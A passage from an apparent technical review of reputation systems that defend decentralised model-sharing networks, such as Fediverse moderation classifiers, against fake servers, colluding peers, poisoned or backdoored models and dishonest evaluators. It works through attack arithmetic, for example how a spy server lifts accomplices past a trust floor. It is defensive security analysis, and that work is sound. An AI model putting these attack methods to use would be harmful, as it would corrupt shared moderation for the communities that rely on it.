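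The defence assumes that an attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each fake identity. This is a poor assumption for ModPair, whose classifiers take little computation to train. An attacker could also make copies of one model look different by adding random noise to unimportant parameters. Honest servers with similar communities might have models similar enough to be mistaken for fakes, which is a problem in a system that pairs servers for their similarity.

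SybilWall's tests also used a fixed network. In many large networks, however, peers keep short lists of other peers and update them by exchanging entries. *AUPE* (2026) describes how malicious peers can promote one another until they are over-represented on honest peers' lists. If fakes make up 20% of a network but half of a server's list, two random picks from the list have a 75% chance of including at least one fake, compared with 36% if the list matched the network. BASALT, one of the stronger defences, becomes less effective when more than 20% of peers are malicious. Newer work includes GRANITE (2025), a framework for training among changing partners, and *Hopper* (2026), which aims to correct biased lists using limited memory.

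### What a false server costs

In the Fediverse, the entry fee is the price of a domain name. A .com name costs roughly $10 to $15 a year, and less familiar endings often cost a dollar or two for the first year. At $12 each, the two names needed to control a three-way vote would cost $24, and matching the 1,360 Pleroma servers one for one would cost about $16,000.

The owner of one domain can create any number of subdomains for free and run a separate server on each, so a new identity doesn't require buying a new domain. A network could count all the subdomains of one domain as a single identity. However, some hosting companies put their customers' servers on subdomains of a shared name, so this rule would treat unrelated honest servers as one.

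Running the fake servers adds little to the cost. A basic ModPair server without the follower shortlist only needs to publish a word vector and a model, and a cheap web host can do that for many domain names at once. Requiring each domain to be at least a year old would make an attacker plan ahead, but it would add only a year's fee and would shut out new servers for a year. A $500 deposit per server would raise the price of two votes to about $1,000, but many volunteers couldn't afford it.

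## Reputation systems built for decentralised training

EigenTrust leaves the hardest step, deciding whether an exchange was good, to the person who downloaded the file. A volunteer can't inspect every update in a network that trains daily. Researchers have therefore built reputation systems that rate peers automatically, based on the models they send and how they behave while sending them. The receiver then uses a peer's score to decide how much weight to give that peer's next model, or whether to use it at all.

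### Early designs with a central judge

*Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) proposed a reputation system for phones that train models for outside organisations. Each organisation rates the phones it has worked with and combines its ratings with those of other organisations using subjective logic, a method that accounts for the uncertainty in each opinion. A phone gets a bad rating if an attack detector flags its update, or if it finished too quickly to have trained on all its data. Organisations then select only phones whose scores are above a threshold.

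The ratings go on a blockchain run by a fixed set of known machines, such as mobile base stations, so nobody can alter them later. However, the blockchain also preserves false ratings, and the design assumes that the organisations are honest.

In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021) tried to give every participant a selfish reason to follow the rules, which they call co-utility. Peers pass updates through one another, so the manager who judges the updates can't tell who made them. In the experiments, a good update earned 0.005 reputation points for its maker and 0.005 for the first peer to pass it on, while a bad update lost its maker 0.01. Newcomers started at 0, which removes the incentive to return under a new name.

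The simulated network had 100 peers, each sending one update a round. One honest peer began sending 80% bad updates in round 100, and its score fell to the level of the other bad peers by about round 260. A bad peer reformed in round 100, and its score caught up with those of the good peers by about round 360. With one round a day, as in FedMod, the first peer's score would take more than five months to fall that far.

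### Scoring neighbours on several signals

RepuNet has neither a manager nor a ledger. In this system, which Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *RepuNet*, built for training without a coordinator, each peer scores its neighbours from 0 to 1 on four signals:

- how closely the neighbour's model resembles the peer's own
- whether an unusual share of its parameters has changed
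- how late the model arrives
- how many messages the neighbour sends

The weight of each signal depends on how far it has moved from its usual value:

wⱼ = |mⱼ − μⱼ| / Σₖ |mₖ − μₖ|

Here mⱼ is the neighbour's current score on signal j and μⱼ is its past average. The peer adds up the weighted scores and averages the total with the neighbour's earlier reputation to get the new reputation. If this is below 0.6, the peer ignores the neighbour's model for that round. Otherwise, it weights the model by the new reputation. Newcomers start at 0.6.

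A published example shows why the changing weights matter. A neighbour began sending poisoned models in round 7, and by round 8 its scores, in the order above, were 0.36, 0.29, 0.94 and 0.87. Their plain average is 0.62, just high enough to pass. By then RepuNet had shifted the weights to 0.43, 0.39, 0.10 and 0.08, which gives 0.43, so good delivery scores couldn't make up for a bad model. But the rule also reacts to honest changes, such as when a server revises its moderation policy and relabels its posts.

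Peers can also combine their own score with a simple average of the scores they receive from neighbours. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues argue that these received scores are trustworthy because only peers running the reputation module can send them. This is a weak safeguard because a malicious peer can also run the module or imitate its messages.

The tests of RepuNet used up to 25 peers and lasted 20 rounds. When 30% of peers sent poisoned models of handwritten digits, the F1 score was 0.68 with RepuNet and 0.36 without it. When 60% were malicious, the scores were 0.41 and 0.16. These comparisons favour RepuNet, because the attack began in round 7 and RepuNet's scores come from round 8, while the undefended scores come from round 11, after more rounds of attack. The paper's abstract gives F1 scores above 95% for digits, but its detailed results range from 0.41 to 0.69.

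RepuNet was more convincing against flooding, where attackers send too many messages. When the flood began in round 1, the attackers' reputations were about 0.3 by round 2, while honest peers' were above 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who paused between bursts regained influence too quickly. In their intermittent poisoning tests, F1 was about 0.68 with or without RepuNet, so the attack had done little harm and the result is weak evidence for or against the defence.

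### Neighbours that back one another up

Colluding peers can make their models resemble one another, which is a problem for any score based on agreement. Bouhaddi and Adi, in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this helps attackers. Each peer in their system takes the median of its neighbours' models, parameter by parameter, and measures each neighbour's distance d from it. The neighbour's trust for the round is

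s = exp(−d / √(V + ε))

where V is the variance of all the neighbours' distances and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The new reputation is 70% of the old one plus 30% of s. Only the peer's own observations count.

Suppose three honest neighbours are each at distance 1 from the median and an attacker is at distance 5. The variance is 3, so each honest neighbour gets a trust score of 0.56 and the attacker gets 0.06. But if an honest neighbour at distance 1.2 replaces the attacker, the variance falls to 0.0075 and all four get almost no trust, unless ε is fairly large. As printed, the formula can give honest neighbours low trust because their distances from the median are similar.

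Every neighbour starts with a reputation of 1. The attacker in the example would still have a reputation of 0.52 after two bad rounds, and it could regain full trust by rejoining under a new name.

The experiments used 50 peers with about four neighbours each, training on handwritten digits for 200 rounds. With one malicious neighbour, the distance rule alone detected it more than 65% of the time. Detection fell to 42% when 40% of the neighbours colluded, and to 18% when all of them did.

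Bouhaddi and Adi therefore added an alarm for collusion. It goes off when a peer's neighbours have suspiciously similar models and most of them have high reputations, but the peer's own model performs badly on the peer's data. The peer then gives its own model 95% of the weight for ten rounds. If the model's performance recovers, the peer gradually gives its neighbours more weight again.

The full defence detected more than 90% of malicious neighbours in every scenario, but the paper doesn't report how often it wrongly flagged honest ones. Where every neighbour is malicious, a peer that flagged everybody would score 100%. The alarm also depends on the peer detecting poor performance, so a coalition sharing a backdoor that doesn't reduce performance would never set it off.

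### Peers that take without giving

Some peers do no sabotage but download other peers' models and share nothing. Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*, designed a score to discourage this, for devices that can send and receive only a few models per round. When more peers ask for a model than a device can serve, it ranks them by

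S = (β₁T + β₂R) × Q

Q is the share of the device's past requests that the other peer answered. T is the share of the peer's models that passed Multi-Krum, and R is higher for peers that ask less often. The weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1. The device uses a similar formula to decide which peers to ask for models.

With equal weights, a peer with T = 0.9 and R = 0.8 scores 0.85 if it answers every request. If it answers one request in four, it scores 0.21 and goes to the back of the queue.

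The experiments used networks of 20 peers, five of them selfish, and 50 peers, ten of them selfish. Honest peers could send five models a round and selfish peers between none and four. The selfish peers received fewer models and ended up with less accurate ones, but they did better the more they shared. Raising the weight of T from 0 to 0.5 widened the gap between the number of models honest and selfish peers received.

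The paper presents the score as a defence against malicious peers too, but its experiments don't include any. Generosity is poor evidence of honesty here, because an attacker wants as many peers as possible to take its model, so it will answer every request.

The multiplication by Q also makes it hard for new devices to join. All the values start at 0, so a newcomer ranks below everyone with a positive score. If a device can already fill its requests from those higher-ranked peers, it never asks the newcomer, whose Q then stays at 0. EigenTrust's 10% allowance exists to prevent this. In a moderation network, the rule would also shut out servers that have no labelled posts and therefore nothing to send, even though they need other servers' models most.

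### A score that forgets

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, use one score to choose training partners, weight their updates and count their votes on whether to adopt the new model. It is a Beta score, named after a probability distribution used for estimating success rates. Each peer has a running total α of good outcomes and β of bad ones, both starting at 1. After each round, the totals change as follows:

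α ← 0.95α + o

β ← 0.95β + (1 − o)

The outcome o is 1 if the peer's update was good and 0 if it was bad. The score is α / (α + β), so a newcomer starts at 0.5. If its first update is good, α becomes 0.95 + 1 = 1.95 and β becomes 0.95. The new score is

1.95 / (1.95 + 0.95) = 0.67

If the update had been bad, the score would have been 0.33.

The factor of 0.95 reduces the weight of old evidence over time. For a peer with a long perfect record, α levels off near 20 and β near 0. One bad update changes them to 19 and 1, a score of 0.95. After 13 bad updates in a row the score is 0.51, and the 14th takes it below a newcomer's. This is far better than under EigenTrust, where 100 good exchanges can outweigh 99 bad ones, but a trusted peer that turns malicious still has about two weeks of daily rounds before its score falls that low.

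The totals also show how much evidence a score is based on. A newcomer and a veteran whose updates are good half the time both score 0.5, but the newcomer's totals add up to 2 and the veteran's to about 20. The system keeps peers out of sensitive decisions until the sum reaches 10, which takes 12 judged rounds. New identities must also wait 100 rounds before they can coordinate training or join the most important votes. Each peer has a separate score for each domain, so it could score 0.85 for images and 0.42 for text.

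Each update's weight in the average is the peer's score multiplied by its number of training examples. A peer that could exaggerate that number would make up for a low score.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The reliability of a Beta score depends on the outcomes used to calculate it. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, at least three other peers test each update on separate parts of a public image set, and the majority decides whether the update improves accuracy. If each evaluator is wrong 15% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time.

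The evaluators' mistakes aren't independent, because the evaluators use similar software and draw on the same image collection. Jia and colleagues estimated the correlation between the mistakes at 0.22. With that correlation, their formula gives an upper limit of 16.9% on the majority's error rate. This limit is cautious and slightly higher than a single evaluator's error rate, so it doesn't show that voting reduces errors.

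Errors at that rate would bring the scores of honest and malicious peers closer together. If an honest peer's updates really help 90% of the time, its score would settle at about 0.76 instead of 0.90. A malicious peer whose updates help 10% of the time would score about 0.24 instead of 0.10. These two would still be easy to separate, but a mediocre honest peer would be harder to tell from a careful attacker.

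The system also penalises evaluators whose votes are statistically linked, in case they are colluding. Honest evaluators vote alike too, because they are judging the same updates, and pairs in this network agreed 82% of the time. A fair test for collusion would have to allow for the agreement expected among honest evaluators.

The researchers ran the system on 1,000 machines in nine cloud regions, 200 of which trained models to recognise small colour photographs. When 20% of trainers reversed their updates, the system reached 72.6% accuracy. FLTrust, which needs a central server with clean data, reached 73.1%, and the best decentralised alternative reached 71.4%. The system's advantage was larger when attackers colluded and kept their updates within the normal range. It reached 67.3% in that test, compared with 58.4% for Krum. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small differences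 mean little.

Choosing partners well made more difference than weighting their updates. In another test, 20% of trainers were unreliable and sent wrong updates 40% of the time. When reputation helped choose the trainers, 91.9% of rounds finished properly without lowering accuracy, compared with 71.8% when trainers were chosen at random.

The scores took about 50 rounds to separate, and until then the system performed about as well as ordinary averaging. Honest peers ended up above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The unreliable peers' scores are lower than expected, because a peer whose updates are right 60% of the time should settle near 0.6 under the Beta formula.

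Reputation also limited the influence of fake identities. With 300 fakes added to 1,000 honest machines, a network using reputation decided correctly whether to accept a new model 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a five-second puzzle and 47.6% with voting by financial stake. If honest peers have an average reputation of 0.85 and fakes 0.5, the fakes have 15% of the voting weight despite being 23% of the network. This protection would disappear if the fakes first behaved well for a few months. Jia and colleagues call this "reputation farming" but did not test it.

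### Rejecting attackers and losing honest peers

A system can respond to a low score by reducing the peer's influence or excluding its update. Shrestha and Joshi (2026) compared these two responses in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*. In their system, a coordinator tests every update on 1,000 images of its own and does not take other peers' opinions into account.

The coordinator doesn't require each update to improve accuracy, because an honest peer with unusual data may lower it. Instead, it compares the change in accuracy g with the median change m among that round's updates:

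z = (g − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the changes from m, and the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median update lowers accuracy by one point and the MAD is also one point. With a limit of −3.5, an update that lowers accuracy by four points passes with a z of −2.0, while one that lowers it by eight points fails with a z of −4.7. An update must also be similar enough to the others in direction and size.

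A peer's trust score is

0.40A + 0.20C + 0.30D + 0.10U

plus a small bonus for recent improvement. A is z converted to a scale from 0 to 1, C is a running average of past A values, D measures agreement in direction and size, and U is how often the peer has recently taken part. The score fades by about 2% for each round a peer sits out.

Newcomers start with a trust score of 0.60. In the experiment with moderately uneven data, established honest peers settled at about 0.48 and attackers at about 0.03. A new identity would therefore have more trust than an established honest peer, so attackers could gain trust by rejoining under new identities (whitewashing). The study avoids this problem by assuming that the system has verified everyone's identity.

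Fifty peers learned to recognise handwritten digits over 100 rounds, with ten taking part in each round. A fifth of the peers were attackers, who labelled every digit as the next one up. The results below are averages of five runs.

| | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with plain averaging | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy with trust weighting alone | 98.4% | 96.4% |
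| Accuracy with trust weighting and screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Malicious updates that screening rejected | 95.82% | 88.55% |
| Honest updates that screening kept | 90.30% | 76.90% |

Trust weighting alone accepted every malicious update but gave those updates very little weight, so it still had the best accuracy on very uneven data. Its lead of about one point is smaller than the variation between runs. Plain averaging's accuracy varied so much between runs that its higher figure on the more uneven data is probably due to chance.

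The percentages make screening look more selective than it is, because honest peers outnumber attackers four to one. With very uneven data, screening rejects about 18 of the 20 malicious updates in every 100 and about 18 of the 80 honest ones, so about half of the rejected updates are honest. If only 5% of peers were attackers and the rejection rates stayed the same, about five in six rejected updates would be honest. In a test with no attackers and moderately uneven data, screening still rejected 10% of updates.

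Rejecting peers apparently isn't worthwhile for accuracy under this attack. Shrestha and Joshi argue that exclusion matters when acceptance has consequences, such as payment or eligibility for future rounds. It would also matter if a system like EigenTrust counted an accepted model as a good exchange, since attackers could then earn trust from updates that the receiver had almost ignored. But a network that punishes rejected peers would do lasting harm to the honest ones among them. The study doesn't establish which honest peers were rejected, though those with the most unusual data are the most likely. The researchers suggest a period of probation instead of a fixed cut-off.

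### Dishonest evaluators

Most of these systems assume that whoever judges the models is honest. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), who work for DGrid AI, dropped that assumption in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*. They study networks that pay for answers produced by language models on independent computers. Evaluators score each answer from 0 to 10, and the combined score determines the payment. These networks don't train models, but a training network that paid contributors according to evaluators' scores would face the same problem of dishonest evaluators.

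The simulation drew three evaluators at a time from a pool of five. Malicious evaluators added random noise to their scores, raised every score, lowered every score, or made large changes only occasionally. The researchers combined the scores using the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and a mean weighted by each evaluator's trust. With three scores, the median and the trimmed mean are the same.

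The paper gives exact figures for the case where 80% of evaluators are malicious:

| Attack | Change in average payment, mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The median was best against scattered errors but worst against coordinated ones, because it follows the majority, which was lying here. These figures don't show how the rules compare when liars are in the minority, where the median should do much better.

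Trust weighting was no better than a plain mean because the update rule also raised trust in malicious evaluators. An evaluator gains trust whenever its score is within 5 points of the combined score, which includes its own. Suppose two honest evaluators give an answer 5 and a malicious one gives it 9. The malicious score pulls the mean up to 6.3, which is only 2.7 points away from 9, so the malicious evaluator gains trust. The honest evaluators gain trust too, and eventually all evaluators reach the maximum and the weights make no difference.

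Evaluators earn more when they agree with the combined score, so when most of them lie, the honest ones lose money. Higher scores also increase what the answering computers earn, which gives their operators a reason to collude with evaluators and split the extra money.

An honest evaluator can still give misleading scores. One of the five scoring models tended to give higher scores to worse answers, and its scores had a correlation of −0.49 with a measure of how closely each answer matched a reference. Taking the mean of all five models' scores gave a correlation of 0.58, and taking the median gave 0.75. Tian and colleagues suggest occasionally including tasks with known answers, so that trust in an evaluator doesn't depend only on its agreement with the others.

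### Attacks missing from the tests

| System | What it scores | Do others' opinions count? | Newcomer's score | Threats tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues | Manager's verdict on each update | No | 0 | Bad updates, including from peers that change sides |
| Marroqui Penalva and colleagues | Similarity, parameter changes, delay, messages | Optionally, as a plain average | 0.6 | Poisoning, delays, flooding |
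| Bouhaddi and Adi | Distance from the neighbours' median | No | 1 | Poisoning by lone attackers and coalitions |
| Herath and colleagues | Sharing, requests, models that pass a filter | No | 0 | Free-riding |
| Jia and colleagues | Whether updates improve accuracy | Yes, by majority vote | 0.5 | Reversed updates, subtle collusion, backdoors, fake identities |
| Shrestha and Joshi | Effect on accuracy, similarity, consistency, participation | No | 0.6 | Flipped labels |

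Only Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor. They reported the model's accuracy on clean images but not how often the backdoor worked, so their result can't show whether the defence stopped it. A peer with a backdoored model could earn an excellent score in any of these systems, as it could under EigenTrust.

The experiments also barely test patient attackers. RepuNet's attackers behaved well for six rounds before attacking, and the traitor in the co-utility simulation waited 100 rounds, but none timed their attacks to keep their scores just above a threshold. The experiments leave out peers that publish false similarity data to get selected, a danger that TPFed's check addresses. Only the work on paid language-model networks tests evaluators who lie.

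For moderation, the most important thing these experiments omit is honest disagreement. Their "uneven data" means that one peer has many sevens and another has few, but every honest peer agrees on what a seven is. Servers with different moderation rules give the same post different labels, and scoring updates by their effect on accuracy can't distinguish sincere disagreement from flipped labels. Screening would therefore probably reject a larger share of honest peers in a moderation network than the 23% it rejected in the hardest digit test.

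## Adding trust scores to a model-sharing network

Nobody appears to have tested EigenTrust on ModPair, or on any other network where social-media servers exchange moderation models. The Fediverse does have a different kind of trust network, Fediseer, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Servers use it to vouch for one another in a chain, and can also endorse or censure a server, but these judgements concern spam and conduct, not models. The design below is therefore untested, and its examples use invented scores.

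### Rating a model instead of a song

In file sharing, an exchange is one download, which the user can judge within minutes. Downloading a model reveals almost nothing about its quality, so a better unit for ModPair is a period of use, such as one week with one version of a model. ModPair keeps its three voting models separate, so a server can record how each one voted on every post. When a moderator later overrules the vote, the record shows which models were wrong. A FedMod server can't trace errors to individual models after averaging them, so it would have to rate each model before merging it.

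Moderators' decisions are a biased sample, though, because moderators mostly see posts that users have reported. If a model passes an abusive post and nobody reports it, the model appears to have been correct. A moderator would therefore also have to check some posts at random. Suppose a server receives 200 posts a day, a moderator checks one in 50, and a model wrongly passes one post in a thousand. The moderator will find such a mistake about once every 250 days. By then the server will have given the model's sender about 35 good weekly ratings.

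The server also needs a standard for "satisfactory". A fixed pass mark would penalise everyone who sends models to a server whose posts are hard to classify, so it seems fairer to rate a model as satisfactory if it made fewer mistakes than the server's own. But the moderator in this example checks only 28 posts a week, of which three or four are toxic if the server is typical. A weekly rating based on so few posts would depend mostly on chance. Rating every two months would raise the number of toxic posts to about 27, but each receiver would then rate each sender only six times a year.

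Automatic ratings would be more plentiful. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a reputation score that needs no labelled data. The score rises slowly when a participant's update is close to the others and falls quickly when it is far from them. The servers could instead test every model on one public set of labelled posts, much as Jia and colleagues do with images. Both methods would save moderators work but impose a common standard, set by the majority in the first and by whoever labels the test posts in the second.

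### Few ratings, spread over few servers

A server that downloads three models a week and rates each one gives at most 156 ratings a year. Most would probably go to the same few senders, because a server's closest matches are unlikely to change much from week to week. In ModPair's test, the 30 servers chose only ten models between them. If the ten senders shared the 90 weekly downloads equally, each would receive nine ratings a week and the other 20 servers would receive none. Unless they were pre-trusted, those 20 would have the same trust score as a new fake server, which is zero.

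Because harm comes to light late, servers must be able to revise their ratings. The simplest way is to attach each rating to a particular version of the model, identified by a hash of the file. If an administrator finds a backdoor in a version that has received 30 good weekly ratings, the server should withdraw all 30 instead of subtracting one point, and it should block the sender. The server should also re-rate a version when the server's moderation rules change or another server publishes evidence against that version.

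The receiver should rate each new version of a model separately. It can keep using the old version while running the new one for a few weeks without giving it a vote. This would catch a sender that replaces a good model with an obviously bad one, but it would miss a well-hidden backdoor.

Ratings should also lose weight according to their age, not the number of ratings made since. The decay factor of 0.95 that Jia and colleagues use halves the weight of old evidence in about 13 or 14 rounds. That takes two weeks if rounds are daily, three months if weekly, and more than two years if a server rates its partners every two months.

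### Bad ratings for different rules

A model can fail on one server because it correctly applies the rules of another. Administrators' existing blocks on servers suggest how often such differences would affect ratings. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (Hassan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) examined data from 1,298 Pleroma servers and found that 95.8% of the users affected by server-wide blocks were not harmful. The study used a lenient test, counting users as harmful only if their posts averaged at least 0.8 for toxicity, profanity or sexual content. Still, one of the most rejected servers, with 65 rejections, was a feminist one whose own terms forbade hate and harassment. The same administrators would be rating models, although rating a model is different from blocking a server.

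EigenTrust counts negative totals as zero, so complaints from mainstream servers don't cancel praise from a minority server. However, it weights praise by the giver's score. If a mainstream server with a score of 0.02 gives half its trust to a sender, that adds 0.008 to the sender's score when a is 0.2. The same praise from a minority server with a score of 0.001 adds 0.0004.

A minority community can also receive a trust score of zero without any complaints against it. Suppose five adult-themed servers exchange models only with one another because their vocabularies match. If none of them is pre-trusted and no outside server rates them, they receive no trust, and EigenTrust cannot distinguish them from a colluding ring. This is more likely with ModPair than it was with file sharing, because ModPair deliberately pairs similar servers.

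The network would then hide these servers' models from the communities that need them most, and give their warnings no weight. It should at least let these servers keep downloading other servers' models, since a low score for sending models is no reason to deny them help.

A more thorough remedy is for each server to keep a private record of models that don't suit it and a separate record of dishonest senders, with only the second counting towards the shared score. A receiving server can judge suitability better from its own posts than from strangers' ratings. Other servers' reports are useful for identifying rare harm and a sender's past conduct, which the receiver can't easily see itself.

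Evidence of dishonesty is also easier to share than a judgement of quality. If senders sign their models, a server that finds a made-up word with a weight of −100 can publish the signed file, and anyone can check it. Labelling a political post differently from the receiver would not count as evidence of dishonesty. People would still dispute some cases, such as a large weight on a word that one community uses proudly and another treats as a slur. A good rating would then mean only that someone had used the model for a while and found no sign of cheating.

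### Who keeps the scores

EigenTrust assigns each peer's score to several other peers, called score managers, and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also have several peers store each reputation. ModPair could probably do without this. Its servers already publish a word vector and a model at fixed web addresses, and they could publish a signed list of ratings at a third address. If 1,360 servers each rated ten others, the whole table would contain 13,600 numbers, few enough for a Raspberry Pi to calculate every score in moments. Each server could do its own calculation, so an attacker would have no score managers to corrupt.

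Fetching every list directly would bring back the 1.8 million requests that ModPair's shortlist was meant to avoid, so servers would have to pass on copies of one another's lists. The signatures would prevent anyone from altering a copy. A dishonest server could still sign different lists for different visitors, but two conflicting lists with the same date would prove it. The lists would also need a common format, because the Fediverse runs on many programs. Respondents to IFTAS's 2026 survey used 58 different platforms.

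Persuading administrators to publish ratings may be harder than any of this. Zhang and colleagues looked at 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users and found that only 20.1% published their blocklists, and fewer than half of those gave reasons. Blocklists were published by 45.3% of servers with 1,000 or more users and 13.9% of those with 10 to 24. If ratings followed the same pattern, the scores would mostly reflect the opinions of large servers' administrators. EigenTrust needs only positive ratings, so administrators could keep their complaints private, but then the repairs that use complaints to detect spies would have no data.

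### Who is trusted first

Kamvar and colleagues note that the founding peers they would pre-trust can stay anonymous, since in the basic version nobody else needs to know who they are. They could not stay anonymous if every server calculated the scores itself, because each would need the list of pre-trusted servers. An attacker could then read the list and know which servers to seek good ratings from.

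The number of pre-trusted servers matters a great deal. Suppose there are five with equal shares, and one turns malicious and gives all its trust to accomplices who trust only one another. Even if no honest server is fooled, the group's total T settles where

T = (1 − a)T + a × 0.2

so T is 0.2. One bad pre-trusted server in five controls a fifth of all trust, and changing a makes no difference. With ten such servers the share would be a tenth, but someone would have to find ten trustworthy administrators.

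The Fediverse's shared blocklists look like a ready-made starting point. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, publishes the most relevant ones. Its Do Not Interact list contains domains that reviewers have investigated and consider a significant risk, and IFTAS says it is extremely unlikely ever to remove one. Its CARIAD list collects blocks already in place on large servers, reflecting the blocking that affects about half of all Mastodon accounts. IFTAS offers versions with agreement thresholds of 51%, 66% and 80% (*deprecation notice cariad domain observatory transition*, 2026). Some moderation software can subscribe to IFTAS's lists automatically.

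A model-sharing server could use these lists to exclude known bad domains with almost no effort. The lists are less useful for deciding whom to trust, because a domain that an attacker bought yesterday isn't on any of them. IFTAS's conditions for CARIAD's source servers are more useful for that purpose. A source must be large and well regarded, have run for at least six months, have its own blocks in place and not appear on IFTAS's denylists. An attacker could meet the last three conditions by importing somebody's blocklist and waiting, so the protection would come mainly from the requirements for size and reputation.

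IFTAS warns that relying on large servers biases CARIAD towards white and global-north views, and that large servers block small servers more readily than big ones. The list also includes Threads, Meta's social network, because many servers have cut it off. Of the 169 servers in Zhang and colleagues' study that explained their blocks, 40 gave Facebook or Meta as a reason. Many administrators have principled objections to the company, but a trust score that started from this list would treat those objections as evidence of bad models. The underlying problem, according to Gehl, who studies the Fediverse's shared blocklists, is that a list is binary and doesn't include its selection criteria.

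A network also needs a way to remove mistaken entries. IFTAS warns that imported lists can discriminate against marginalised communities, and advises administrators to allow appeals. CARIAD appeals usually take up to three business days, but must be written in English. EigenTrust has no appeal procedure, so a network using it would have to add one.

The network also shouldn't depend on one organisation. In 2025, Fediverse Report described how IFTAS was closing most of its services for lack of money, including FediCheck, which distributed shared blocklists. Roth and Lai (2024) interviewed 32 developers, moderators and researchers for *Securing Federated Platforms* and found the same lack of sustainable funding across federated social media. IFTAS also says that it does not want to become a centralising authority. It would be safer to divide the initial trust among several groups with different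 languages and politics, although each group could still do damage in proportion to its share.

### Choosing three partners

Once the trust scores exist, a server has to combine them with similarity to choose its partners. Suppose it needs three partners and has six candidates. A, B, C and D are honest, while X and Y are attackers that have copied the server's word vector.

| Server | Similarity | Trust | Similarity × trust |
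|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.192 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.144 |
| X | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Y | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Similarity alone selects X, Y and A, so the attackers control the vote. Multiplying similarity by trust selects A, D and B. This keeps the attackers out but also lets in D, a server whose popularity elsewhere doesn't make up for having little in common with the receiver.

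A better rule is to discard every candidate with a trust score below 0.05 and then choose among the rest by similarity. That selects A, B and C. Above the threshold, a higher trust score gives a server no further advantage, which should prevent one server from dominating, as Kamvar and colleagues saw when everyone downloaded from the top-ranked peer.

The minimum trust score has to suit the size of the network. Trust scores add up to 1, so at most 20 servers can reach 0.05, and in a network of 1,360 servers the average score is about 0.0007. A minimum set as a fraction of the average would adapt as servers joined, but an attacker could then lower it by adding fake servers.

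A single spy can get X and Y past the trust floor by sending good models itself. Suppose server S does this, perhaps with models copied from someone else, and has earned a trust score of 0.10, the same as C. It then divides all its trust equally between X and Y. If a is 0.2, this adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to each, ignoring the smaller effects on everyone else. X and Y rise to 0.06, pass the floor and win on similarity, so the server choosing models again selects X, Y and A.

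The spy needs even less trust if X and Y trust only each other. With a at 0.2, a closed pair's total is four times the trust it receives from others in a round. X and Y's original total of 0.04 therefore came from 0.01 of outside trust, and reaching 0.10 takes 0.025. S has to supply only the missing 0.015, so a spy whose own score is far below the floor can lift two accomplices above it. With a at 0.5, S would have to supply about 0.06.

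The receiver could require at least two servers to vouch for each partner. The Bad Space, a catalogue of harmful Fediverse servers, uses a similar rule for accusations and lists a server only after at least two communities have flagged it independently. To get past the receiver's rule, the attacker would need a second spy, which is not hard to add.

Forbidding two partners that both depend on the same server to vouch for them would also help. X and Y both depend on S, so only one of them could join A and B, and the attackers would have one vote instead of two. Two spies with separate accomplices could still get round this rule, and in a small network it might exclude honest servers that happen to have the same server vouching for them.

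### Narrower kinds of trust

Personal trust is the most direct way to handle disagreement about rules. If each server calculates its own scores, it can also choose its own pre-trusted servers. The administrator of an adult-themed server could start with two servers run by people they know, and trust would reach the rest of that community without passing through mainstream servers. But a new administrator may know nobody, and a busy one will accept whatever the software suggests. The default list would then determine the pre-trusted servers for most of the network.

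EigenTrust lets a server combine its own ratings with the network's trust scores, but this helps less than it would in file sharing, because a server that has used only a handful of models has no ratings for the others.

Trust could also vary by topic, since a server may have excellent judgement about spam but unusual rules about nudity. Bin Zia and colleagues sorted posts on the 30 Pleroma servers into 13 topics. A moderator who checks 28 posts a week would see about two per topic on average, and only about one on politics, so 13 separate scores would be mostly noise.

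Dividing models into two broad categories might work, with shared trust scores for spam models and personal scores for models that judge speech. In Zhang and colleagues' study, spam was the most common reason for blocking, cited by 69.8% of the servers that gave reasons, while 21.9% cited adult content. This suggests, but does not prove, that administrators agree more about spam. Under this scheme, ModPair would need two classifiers instead of its single toxicity classifier.

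The spy attack calls for a different separation, between trust in a server's models and trust in its ratings. S deserves its score of 0.10 as a sender, but it hasn't shown that it recommends good servers. If the network ignored S's recommendations until other servers had tried the models it praised, X and Y would stay at 0.02.

The difficulty is again the small number of exchanges. If each of 1,360 servers chose three partners at random, two particular servers would have a partner in common less than 1% of the time. Similar servers would share partners more often, but a receiver would still have few chances to compare its experience with a rater's. A spy could also give honest ratings for a year before praising X and Y. Separate scores would make the attack slower and more laborious, but honest newcomers would also take longer to gain influence.

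### Large servers and small circles

Bin Zia and colleagues feared that large servers would bias moderation. They also warned that widely used models could "drown out" fringe servers' models that are good at spotting particular kinds of abuse. EigenTrust would probably make both problems worse, because large servers are the most likely to be pre-trusted and to publish ratings, and models that many servers use receive the most positive ratings.

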